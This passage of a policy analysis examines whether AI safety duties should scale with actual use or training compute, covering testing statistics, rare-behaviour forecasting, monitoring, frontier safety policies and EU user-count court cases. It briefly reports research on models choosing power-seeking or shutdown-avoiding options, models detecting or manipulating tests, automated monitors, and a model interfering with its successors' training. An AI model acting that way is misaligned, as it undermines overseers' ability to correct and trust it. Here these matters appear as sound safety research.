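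With one failure in n tests, the 95 percent limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 47,000 tests to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

The company may not need to hold the daily number of failures constant. Each of the 10 million uses is as safe as each of the original million, and ten times as many people benefit. If users bear the harm and can judge the risk, limiting only the failure rate seems reasonable. The total matters more when failures hurt people who never chose to use the assistant, or when they strain services that don't grow with its number of users, such as courts and hospitals.

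### When tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask. Three hundred thousand variations on a few questions would meet the required number of tests but reveal very little about the failure rate in actual use.

Fast growth makes this assumption less reliable, because the next 9 million daily uses may differ from the first million. Suppose 5 percent of the new requests are in a language that the tests left out. The clean record then doesn't cover 450,000 of the 10 million daily uses, and more tests in the languages already tested won't help. Attackers also change their requests when earlier ones fail. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI models may also increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

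Reviewing real requests can provide part of the missing evidence. If, after release, the company reviews 30,000 random requests a day and finds no failures, it will have 300,000 clean results from real users in ten days. A company that badly underestimated its audience can therefore catch up quickly, although the public bears the extra risk in the meantime. This is acceptable only for failures that reviewers can recognise and that society can tolerate for a few days.

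Counting failure-free results is impractical for very rare failures. If a model is used 10 million times a day, showing that it fails at most once a year would take about 11 billion tests without a failure, as many as three years of use.

### Predicting failures that tests haven't found

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on Anthropic's models.

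A model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. The chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour is called the request's elicitation probability. A model calculates a probability for each token it might write next, so researchers can work out the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it.

As a set of requests grows, the elicitation probability of its most dangerous request usually rises, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. Suppose the invented company tries 1,000 requests. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer (10^-6), and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10^-4). Moving from the worst 1 in 100 requests to the worst 1 in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4.

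The method assumes the exponent shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests would then have an exponent of about −2.7, which is a chance of 1 in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 would have an exponent of about −1.8, or 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line through the ten highest results, with the logarithm of the number of requests on one axis and −ln(−ln p) on the other.

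In their main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for making each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the prediction with the measured value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training.

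Across these settings, 72 percent of predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured value. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler statistical method. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

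A second experiment, on ordinary use, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their predictions of how likely it was to choose the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in cases where the small test had found no clear problem, which are the cases where a company would need a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

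A company with ten times the expected use can extend the same line one step further instead of running ten times as many tests. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of requests, but they checked it only for increases of up to about a thousandfold and assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones. Errors this large make a reassuring forecast a weak reason to exempt a widely used model from a duty, though a worrying forecast is still a good reason to investigate.

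They also suggest repeating the calculation on live requests to estimate how much longer a service can run at low risk. The company could then update the estimate as its audience grew and rely less on a forecast of use made before release.

### Reviewing conversations after release

Suppose the company reviews 10,000 random conversations to look for a problem that occurs once in 10,000. The chance that the review finds no cases is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent, so it finds at least one about 63 percent of the time. These chances are the same whether the sample comes from 1 million conversations or 10 million. To raise the chance of finding a case to 95 percent, the company has to review 30,000 conversations, the number given by the rule of three.

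If the number of harmful conversations stays constant, however, the company must review more conversations as use grows to have the same chance of finding one. Suppose a small group of fraudsters produces 100 harmful conversations while total use rises from 1 million to 10 million conversations. The harmful share falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that a review of 10,000 conversations finds any of them falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. The company would have to review 100,000 to restore the original chance.

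A defect in the model usually affects a roughly constant share of conversations, while a fixed group of abusers becomes harder to find as ordinary use grows. The company won't always know which kind of problem it has, but it can supplement random reviews by checking complaints and searching for suspicious accounts.

The invented company can also have software check every conversation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors that use little compute examine every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. That figure comes from training and testing, where the added compute varies widely, so it may not apply to a consumer chatbot. At 20 percent, the company would need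 4 × 10^22 FLOP a month for monitoring at 1 million users and 4 × 10^23 at 10 million.

Because monitoring remains a constant share of the total cost, a wrong forecast wouldn't disrupt its budget much more than the budget for running the model. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the number of harmful conversations stays at 100 as use grows, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. At 1 million conversations, staff receive about 1,090 alerts, of which 8 percent are real. At 10 million, they receive about 10,090, of which fewer than 1 percent are real, so finding the same 90 cases takes more than nine times the work.

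| Task | Effort needed if use grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| Estimate the share of answers that are faulty | Same sample size |
| Detect a defect that affects a fixed share of conversations | Same sample size |
| Keep possible failures per day below a fixed number | Ten times as many clean tests |
| Find a fixed number of harmful conversations by random review | Ten times as many reviews |
| Check every conversation automatically | Ten times the computing and about ten times the false alarms |
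| Investigate complaints | About ten times the staff |
| Test whether the model can help someone build a weapon | Same, unless the model or its tools change |

As use grows, a law should require more investigation, more checks on individual conversations, and more of the tests meant to limit the total number of failures. It can require a fixed amount of work for ability tests and audits of the error rate.

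This could also reduce the regulator's work in the invented market. Instead of rereading one complaint file in ten, it could reread 100 random files a month at any volume, which one inspector could do however wrong the forecast was. If all 100 were in order, the regulator could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the company had mishandled no more than about 3 percent of complaints. At ten times the forecast volume, though, 3 percent would be ten times as many people, which may be a reason to ask for a larger sample.

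### When AI companies repeat their evaluations

Having more users doesn't make a model more capable, so the leading developers' safety policies call for repeating ability tests when the model changes or enough time has passed since the last test.

Some early AI safety policies set numerical intervals for testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

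A company that kept pace with the growth in compute and the improvements in algorithms described earlier would take about seven months to reach a fourfold increase. The two conditions would therefore normally trigger a new assessment at about the same time, and the compute condition would matter mainly if progress suddenly accelerated.

Anthropic's interval between evaluations was previously three months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it completed one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may be sensible, but it also means that a company relaxed its own deadline after missing it. Anthropic also found that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods how far a model was from a dangerous ability, and a fixed interval depends on such a prediction.

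The current policies rely more on judgement. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to produce the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

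Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer includes the sixfold and three-month intervals. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment if a later version has improved materially in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. It runs lighter checks after each round of later training to see whether this has happened.

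OpenAI also tests models before release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), new testing can follow an unexpected jump in ability or a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it. OpenAI has since added checks during development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November, a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

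None of these triggers is a set number of users. OpenAI's list of changes only gives examples, so a huge increase in use might qualify if it made an earlier safety report inapplicable, but the company doesn't say so. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. The size of the audience can affect how much risk Google DeepMind accepts, even though growth in that audience doesn't prompt a new test.

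This is a reasonable way to schedule ability tests, but the company itself now decides what counts as a material improvement. Outsiders could at least have argued about whether effective compute had grown sixfold. The policies also leave a gap when a model stays the same but its users change. Someone has to notice, through monitoring, that people are using it in ways the original tests didn't cover.

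### California's mileage rules for driverless cars

Under California rules that began to take effect on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test a driverless vehicle with a safety driver on board, and then without one, before the vehicle can enter commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* gives the minimum as 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. At least 200,000 of a heavy truck's 1 million total test miles must be in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

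If a car completed all 100,000 miles without a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 1 in 33,000 miles. For a truck, the limit would be 1 in 333,000 miles. Requiring more miles for trucks makes sense because a heavy truck can do more damage in a crash. But only the driverless half of the mileage closely resembles commercial service, and counting only that half doubles both limits. Fatal crashes are far rarer than this even with human drivers, so the mileage can reveal common faults but can't show that a vehicle is safer than a human driver.

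The minimum also doesn't depend on the size of the planned fleet. After 100,000 clean miles, a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day could still have a serious failure about every three days, and one that drives 100,000 miles a day could have three a day. California relies on other measures to address this risk. Manufacturers must submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, Trucking Dive reports. They also need a permit modification for certain changes, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can revoke a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, according to Covington.

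The fixed sequence is useful for AI because it makes the forecast less important. Suppose the invented company had to limit its assistant to 100,000 uses a day until it had reviewed 300,000 of them without finding a serious failure. If it reviewed every use, it could meet this condition in three days, before its audience could reach 10 million. The rule would work equally well if the company had expected 1 million users or had no forecast. But it would delay a popular product and be useless against a failure that must not happen even once.

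### Harms that add up and harms from a single misuse

For harms that build up gradually, such as those from slanted political answers or poor medical advice, the total harm is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. Duties that grow with actual use suit this kind of harm because a company that monitors its service can notice the first cases and have time to correct the problem.

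OpenAI's main safety policy concentrates on a different kind of harm. The risks that OpenAI tracks most closely must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They must also be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI left out persuasion because it didn't fit these criteria.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues there that monitoring after release often addresses this risk better than testing before release. This fits the arithmetic, since manipulation usually causes harm through many conversations. But sampling conversations might reveal misuse too late if it involves a weapon that could kill thousands.

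The number of users is also a poor measure of the danger from a determined attacker. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a person who runs a script that asks 30,000 times has a 95 percent chance of getting one. Those attempts would be 3 percent of a day's use at 1 million uses a day and 0.3 percent at 10 million, but the attacker's chance would be the same. Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance of a harmful answer can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. Limits on repeated attempts by one account would help more than duties based on the number of users.

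Volume matters if the model itself causes a catastrophe through a rare random error. If it makes one such error per billion uses, the chance of at least one in a year is about 31 percent at 1 million uses a day and 97 percent at 10 million. But most uses of a chatbot can't cause a catastrophe, so the relevant volume is the number of actions taken by AI agents with access to important systems. A count of users hardly reflects that number.

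Anthropic's table of "capability or usage" thresholds comes close to this measure. One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act independently and deceptively. It doesn't specify a number of users or actions. In the near term, Anthropic expects the entry to apply mostly to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors.

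AI systems used only by a company's employees may have just a few thousand users. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. A count of public users would leave out all of this internal use.

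## Whether actual use can be counted, checked and manipulated

A law that ties monitoring to actual use needs a usage figure that companies can produce, regulators can check and courts will uphold. AI companies have little experience with such figures, but online platforms in the EU have been reporting user numbers since early 2023, and several have gone to court over them.

### Difficulties of counting

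A company could report how many users it has, how many requests they send, how many tokens its model processes or how much inference compute it uses. The last three are fairly easy to total if the company runs the model itself, because its own servers handle every request. Users are harder to count because requests come from devices and accounts, and the company has to estimate how many people are behind them.

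The estimate is least reliable for people without accounts. Someone who opens the hypothetical company's assistant at home, at work and on a phone may be counted as three users, while 500 pupils who share one school's network address may be counted as one. The true number of users without accounts could therefore be far higher or lower than the company's estimate of 100,000.

A business customer such as the tutoring firm, with its 3 million students, causes a bigger error in the number of users. The students' requests all pass through the invented company's servers, so the company's totals for requests, tokens and compute are complete. But the scheme that Röttger and colleagues propose relies on the tutoring firm's own count of users, and the accuracy of that count depends on the firm's method.

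Adding the two companies' figures counts some people twice. If a tenth of the students also use the invented company's own app, the combined figure of about 4 million is 300,000 too high. This error matters only if the threshold lies between 3.7 and 4 million. To remove the overlap, the companies would have to compare their user lists, which is the kind of tracking that privacy rules are meant to limit.

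With AI agents, the number of requests can grow much faster than the number of users. A million people who each send 30 requests a month produce 30 million requests. If 1,000 business customers each run an agent that sends 30,000 requests a month, they double that total but raise the number of users by only 0.1 percent. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule adds nothing to reach, which counts only people. Under platform law, companies are also supposed to exclude bots from the count where possible, but lawmakers probably did not have in mind an agent that handles a customer's invoices.

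Tokens and inference compute do reflect the agent's work, but models divide text into tokens differently, and a token takes twice as much compute in a model with twice as many active parameters. A token threshold would therefore treat small and large models alike. Setting the threshold in compute instead would favour whichever company runs its model most efficiently.

All four measures fail when people download a model and run it on their own machines. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference, but based the ratings on commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in coverage. A cloud company that hosts a downloaded model for others can still report usage, but nobody receives a log from a private computer. Training compute has a clear advantage here, because the developer used it before release and further copies don't change it.

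| Difficulty | Users | Requests | Tokens and inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | Too high or too low | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| One API customer serving millions | Far too low unless the customer reports | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| One person using several products | Too high | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Agents working without a person | Hardly register | Rise far faster than the audience | Reflect the work but not the audience |
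| Open models on private machines | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Privacy limits | Duplicates are hard to remove | Little effect on monthly totals | Little effect on monthly totals |

A regulator worried about slanted political answers needs the user count despite these errors. The EU's courts have had to decide how much error such a count may contain.

### Zalando and the visitors who count

The Digital Services Act counts "active recipients", the people who use a platform or see the information it hosts for others. Zalando sells clothes itself and also hosts other sellers on its site, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the Act. In April 2023 the European Commission designated it a very large platform, with more than 83 million monthly users against a threshold of 45 million. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on other sellers'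 share of the value of its sales.

The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, rejected this on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando couldn't tell which of its 83 million visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando and other sellers shared a single page for some products, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the value of sales was also the wrong measure, because a person can see a product without buying anything.

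A simple calculation supports the court. Zalando's figure is about 36 percent of its visitors. If 36 percent of product pages carried another seller's information and visitors chose pages at random, someone who looked at only two pages would have a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one such page. About 49 million people would then count, putting Zalando over the threshold.

The same thing would happen to an AI service that sends some requests to a large model and the rest to a small one. If 36 percent of requests go to the large model, 99 percent of people who send ten requests will use it at least once. Counting users separately for each model would give almost the same number for both, although the small model handles most of the requests. Requiring a minimum number of requests, which Röttger and colleagues want anyway, would reduce this effect but not remove it for frequent users.

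Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* reports that the judgment also requires platforms to count people they know saw the hosted information, even if those people didn't register or buy anything, refused cookies, or used the app instead of the website. Platforms may ignore accidental visits. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that the minimum visit length platforms use to exclude these ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, and that Zalando had chosen 10. Two identical services could therefore lawfully report different audience sizes.

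A company that can't remove duplicates or bots without processing more personal data effectively has to overestimate its number of users. The court accepted this because the number only has to show whether a service has more than 45 million users. It considered overestimates harmless for that purpose, unlike underestimates, which defeat it. This is a workable answer to the privacy problem for a service of Zalando's size.

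Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It complained to Euronews (2025) that the law applies unevenly because there is no common method for counting users.

### Three figures for the same six months

An overestimate matters for a service near the threshold, as it did for Stripchat, a pornographic video-chat site. In February 2023 its owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users in the EU. It got this figure by taking data from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, and deducting 49 percent for people who left after seeing one page.

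The Commission used the same firm's data and arrived at more than 62 million. A filter had already removed many of these short visits from the figure for unique visitors, so Technius had in effect deducted some of them twice. The Commission designated Stripchat on 20 December 2023, according to Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande*. Similarweb then revised its method. Its new estimate for the original period was 37.3 million, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). That is 40 percent below the figure the Commission had used and under the threshold.

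The General Court still upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. It held that a decision's legality depends on the information available when the Commission took it. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the court thought reopening decisions whenever an estimate changed would create too much uncertainty, particularly because the algorithms behind these estimates are volatile. The court also held that the Commission didn't have to clean the data when the company hadn't. Technius can still appeal on points of law.

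The Commission had ended the designation more than a year earlier, in May 2025. Under the Act, the duties start and end four months after the designation does, so Stripchat was under the heavier rules from about April 2024 to September 2025. The court's position is reasonable as a rule about legality, but it leaves a company that was probably below the threshold with about 17 months of audits and risk assessments and no compensation.

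The three figures differ by a factor of about two. Erben and colleagues expect two estimates of a model's training compute to differ by up to the same factor when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. So user counts aren't obviously less precise than compute estimates. But each platform chooses its own way of counting people, whereas the Commission has published detailed guidance on which computation to include in a training total.

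A count can also become unreliable when the product changes. In June 2026 the General Court ruled on two of Meta's services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital companies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it accepted the Commission's count for Messenger but annulled the designation of Marketplace, partly because the method of identifying business users no longer fitted the service after Meta changed it in 2023. AI companies change their products more often, so a method for counting their users would need regular revision.

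### User numbers as the basis for a fee

Errors matter more when a duty is proportional to use. The Commission charges very large platforms a yearly fee for their supervision and divides the cost largely in proportion to their user numbers. For the 2023 fee, it applied one method to all the platforms, with data from the analytics firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower, instead of using the platforms' own figures. The platforms had counted users in different ways, and some kept their data or methods confidential. Meta and TikTok each sued the Commission.

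On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), it nevertheless accepted most of what the Commission did. The Commission could use other firms' estimates and had good reason to apply a common method, since each service's fee depends on its size relative to the others. But the Commission was wrong to put the method in an annex to the individual fee decisions. The method was an essential part of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act, which national experts see in draft and to which Parliament and the Council can object.

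Suppose three platforms with 50, 50 and 100 million users share a €40 million fee in proportion to their users, so they pay €10 million, €10 million and €20 million. If the Commission counts every user twice, the fees stay the same. If it doubles only the first platform's figure, that platform pays €16 million, and the others pay €8 million and €16 million. Neither error would affect whether the platforms exceed the 45 million users needed for designation. Using the same counting method for every platform is therefore more important for the fee than for designation, even if the method overcounts somewhat.

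The court didn't make the Commission refund the money, because the companies still owed a fee and the Commission needed it to pay for supervision. The old decisions stay in effect until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. That period hasn't begun, because appeals are pending. The Commission appealed on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists 11 cases about these fees that were pending as of March 2026. Google, Amazon and Zalando had also sued, as had Stripchat, which challenged a fee decision from the year its designation ended.

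Garot reads the judgments as obliging the Commission to adopt a single method for every purpose under the Act. The Commission seems in no hurry to do so. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, reported in February that the work had lost priority, and by November there was still no act setting out the method. The General Court has also reduced the pressure on the Commission by ruling, in the Zalando and Stripchat cases, that designation is lawful without one. An AI law that relied on user numbers could avoid much of this litigation by stating the counting method before the first reports were due.

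### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Changing one's behaviour to influence a measurement is different from disagreeing about the method, and the better-known example comes from bank regulation. Banks whose failure would endanger the financial system must hold extra capital, and regulators decide how much by scoring features such as their size and their links with other banks. Many of these figures have traditionally described the bank on the last day of the year.

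In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a 2019 European Central Bank working paper, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow found that such banks cut back a range of the measured activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at those that could adjust their balance sheets easily. Banks have other reasons to look smaller in December, including taxes and levies based on year-end figures, but the scoring probably contributed, since banks with more to gain from it made larger cuts. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

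Suppose a service has 5.4 million users in each of eleven months and 4.8 million in the twelfth. It falls below a threshold of 5 million if only the twelfth month counts, but its average for the year is 5.35 million. To bring that average below 5 million, the company would need a much deeper or longer fall in use, and would forgo the income from the lost customers.

For the same reason, AI companies are less likely than banks to shrink temporarily to get a lower measurement. A bank can cut some short-term business and restore it days later, whereas people who can't reach a chatbot may try a rival's. The larger risk is that a company reports its use inaccurately, which it could also do with its training compute. The bank evidence shows that large, closely supervised companies respond to how regulators measure them, but it doesn't show how often AI companies would misreport.

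### Checking training compute and checking use

Erben and colleagues separate two tasks for a regulator verifying training compute: checking the totals that companies declare, and finding out whether they have left any training runs undeclared. Comparing the two compute estimates helps with the first task. Cloud providers' billing records help with both, because the customer behind a large run is easy to identify. Erben and colleagues also suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

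Whistleblowers can reveal things that the records don't contain. An invoice shows that a company rented chips, but an employee can say whether it used them for training, for serving customers or for an experiment it later abandoned. Protecting whistleblowers matters most where the developer owns its data centres, because no independent cloud company then holds a second set of records. But an employee has to know that something is wrong and be willing to report it, so a regulator can't treat silence as confirmation that the developer's account of its use is accurate.

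Most of these checks would work for use too. The Commission already runs a whistleblower tool for the Digital Services Act. A regulator could also compare a company's reported tokens with its bills to customers, and its reported number of users with its hardware. At 1 million users, the invented company needs 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month. If its chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and average 10 percent of it, about 770 chips would be enough. If the company reported 1 million users but ran 8,000 such chips for its assistant, an auditor would have reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a small number of customers with very busy agents, so the comparison can help an auditor decide where to look but doesn't replace the count.

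Reporting use would take more work than reporting training compute, however. A developer declares a model's training compute and updates the total if it trains the model further, while use changes every month at every company that hosts the model. If 300 hosts reported monthly, the regulator would receive 3,600 reports a year. Cloud providers' knowledge of their customers also helps less with inference, which Ansari notes involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, rather than a few long jobs for identifiable customers.

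Ansari found that commercial technology already supports 15 of the 20 mechanisms. This is encouraging evidence that records exist, but weaker evidence that they can be trusted, because the finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. The ratings are mainly one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven mechanisms in a sample.

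On this evidence, training compute is easier to verify for models well above the threshold, and it is the only one of these measures that still works after a model is openly released. Use can be verified well enough to support duties for large commercial services, but it would be a poor basis for distinguishing a service with 5.1 million users from one with 4.9 million.

### What averaging, audits and exit rules can repair

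Averaging evens out a single unusual month but doesn't correct an error that recurs every month. Stripchat's figures were six-month averages, yet they ranged from 31.8 million to 62 million because of disagreement about which visits to count.

An audit can find that sort of error if the auditor has a standard to apply. With the server logs, an outsider can repeat the calculation, test how many "users" are bots and check whether a deduction has been made twice. Without a prescribed method, the auditor can say that a 10-second minimum visit is defensible but not that it is correct. Publishing exact figures would also help, because a regulator can't tell whether a service is growing towards the threshold if the platform states only that it has fewer than 45 million users. Many platforms do this, and Mason Hayes & Curran note that the court did not criticise it. For AI companies, it would make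 sense to concentrate audits on services within a factor of two of a threshold, where a plausible counting error could change the result.

Exit rules limit how long a service stays designated by mistake. The Digital Services Act's one-year waiting period makes sense for a service whose audience has fallen, but less sense for one whose original count was wrong. A law could release a miscounted service as soon as an auditor confirms the corrected figure, without declaring the earlier designation unlawful. This would address the General Court's concern about certainty, and it would have shortened Stripchat's 17-month designation.

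Fees are easier to correct afterwards than audits a company has already carried out. The Commission expected its supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus of €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. This corrects the total that platforms pay, but not the share of a platform whose users the Commission miscounted. A fee based on use therefore also needs a way to recalculate each company's share.

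## What AI regulators did when compute and user numbers departed from expectations

Many more models have passed the AI Act's compute threshold than had when negotiators agreed on it, but the European Commission has left the threshold unchanged. ChatGPT's EU audience grew to several times the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act's heavier duties can apply, and the Commission took about ten months to bring ChatGPT under those duties. California's officials don't have to make their first yearly recommendations on the state's definitions until 2027.

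### How many models have passed 10^25 FLOP

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. By the end of that year, four models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the historical data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning. The number rose to 24 a year later and to about 30 by April 2025. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models.

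Epoch AI has since raised its count to 33. The newest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

Many of the estimates are rough because developers publish little. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For eight models it gives no figure, but infers from their performance and their developers' hardware that they probably exceeded 10^25. It estimates others from their scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. Six models on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could put one of them on the wrong side of 10^25.

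The number of models with legal duties differs from 33. Three of the 33 generate video, and Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether such models count as general-purpose AI. The Act also doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, which may exclude some of the Chinese ones. Article 111 gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which include almost all of the 33.

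Just 12 developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. This makes the job somewhat easier for the regulator, which can examine a company's security or incident reporting once for several models. The small number of developers also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

### How the forecasts compare

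Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. If they counted the same kind of model as Epoch AI, the lowest projection was too low from the start, because Epoch AI had found about 30 by April 2025.

Kumar and Manning made much narrower forecasts in April 2025. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40 percent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of it.

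They also had to guess how much of each year's training compute the largest model would use. At most two developers can train a model of that size if it uses half the compute, compared with 20 if it uses 5 percent. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median total number of models released by the end of each year and the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

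| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has been accurate as far as anyone can check. The midpoint between its figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34, and Epoch AI's list, which stops around mid-2025, has 33. Kumar and Manning report that their ranges contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence because they fitted the model to data from those years.

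Their ranges are probably too narrow. They account for uncertainty about growth and how developers divide their compute, but not for models missing from the database. The database includes only "notable" models, such as those with many citations, high costs or record test scores. Almost every model near the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable. As the largest models grow, 10^25 FLOP will fall further below the frontier, and the database will miss more of the models above that threshold.

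However, the totals include every model ever released, and companies eventually withdraw old ones. The number of new models each year may be more useful for planning a regulator's budget. The middle forecast implies 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is about one person per new model, not counting older models or those missing from the database.

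Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would return the Commission's workload to its level two years earlier, and it would then grow much as before. The table's forecasts for 10^26 in 2026, 2027 and 2028 are 24, 47 and 81, almost the same as those for 10^25 two years earlier.

In May 2025, Epoch AI made its own forecast for 10^26, expecting about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. The first two figures are close to Kumar and Manning's, but the third is well above their 47. Epoch AI thought the figure for 2027 could be from 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies compete at the frontier. None of these forecasts is fully independent of the others, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues.

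### GPT-5 and the miss in the other direction

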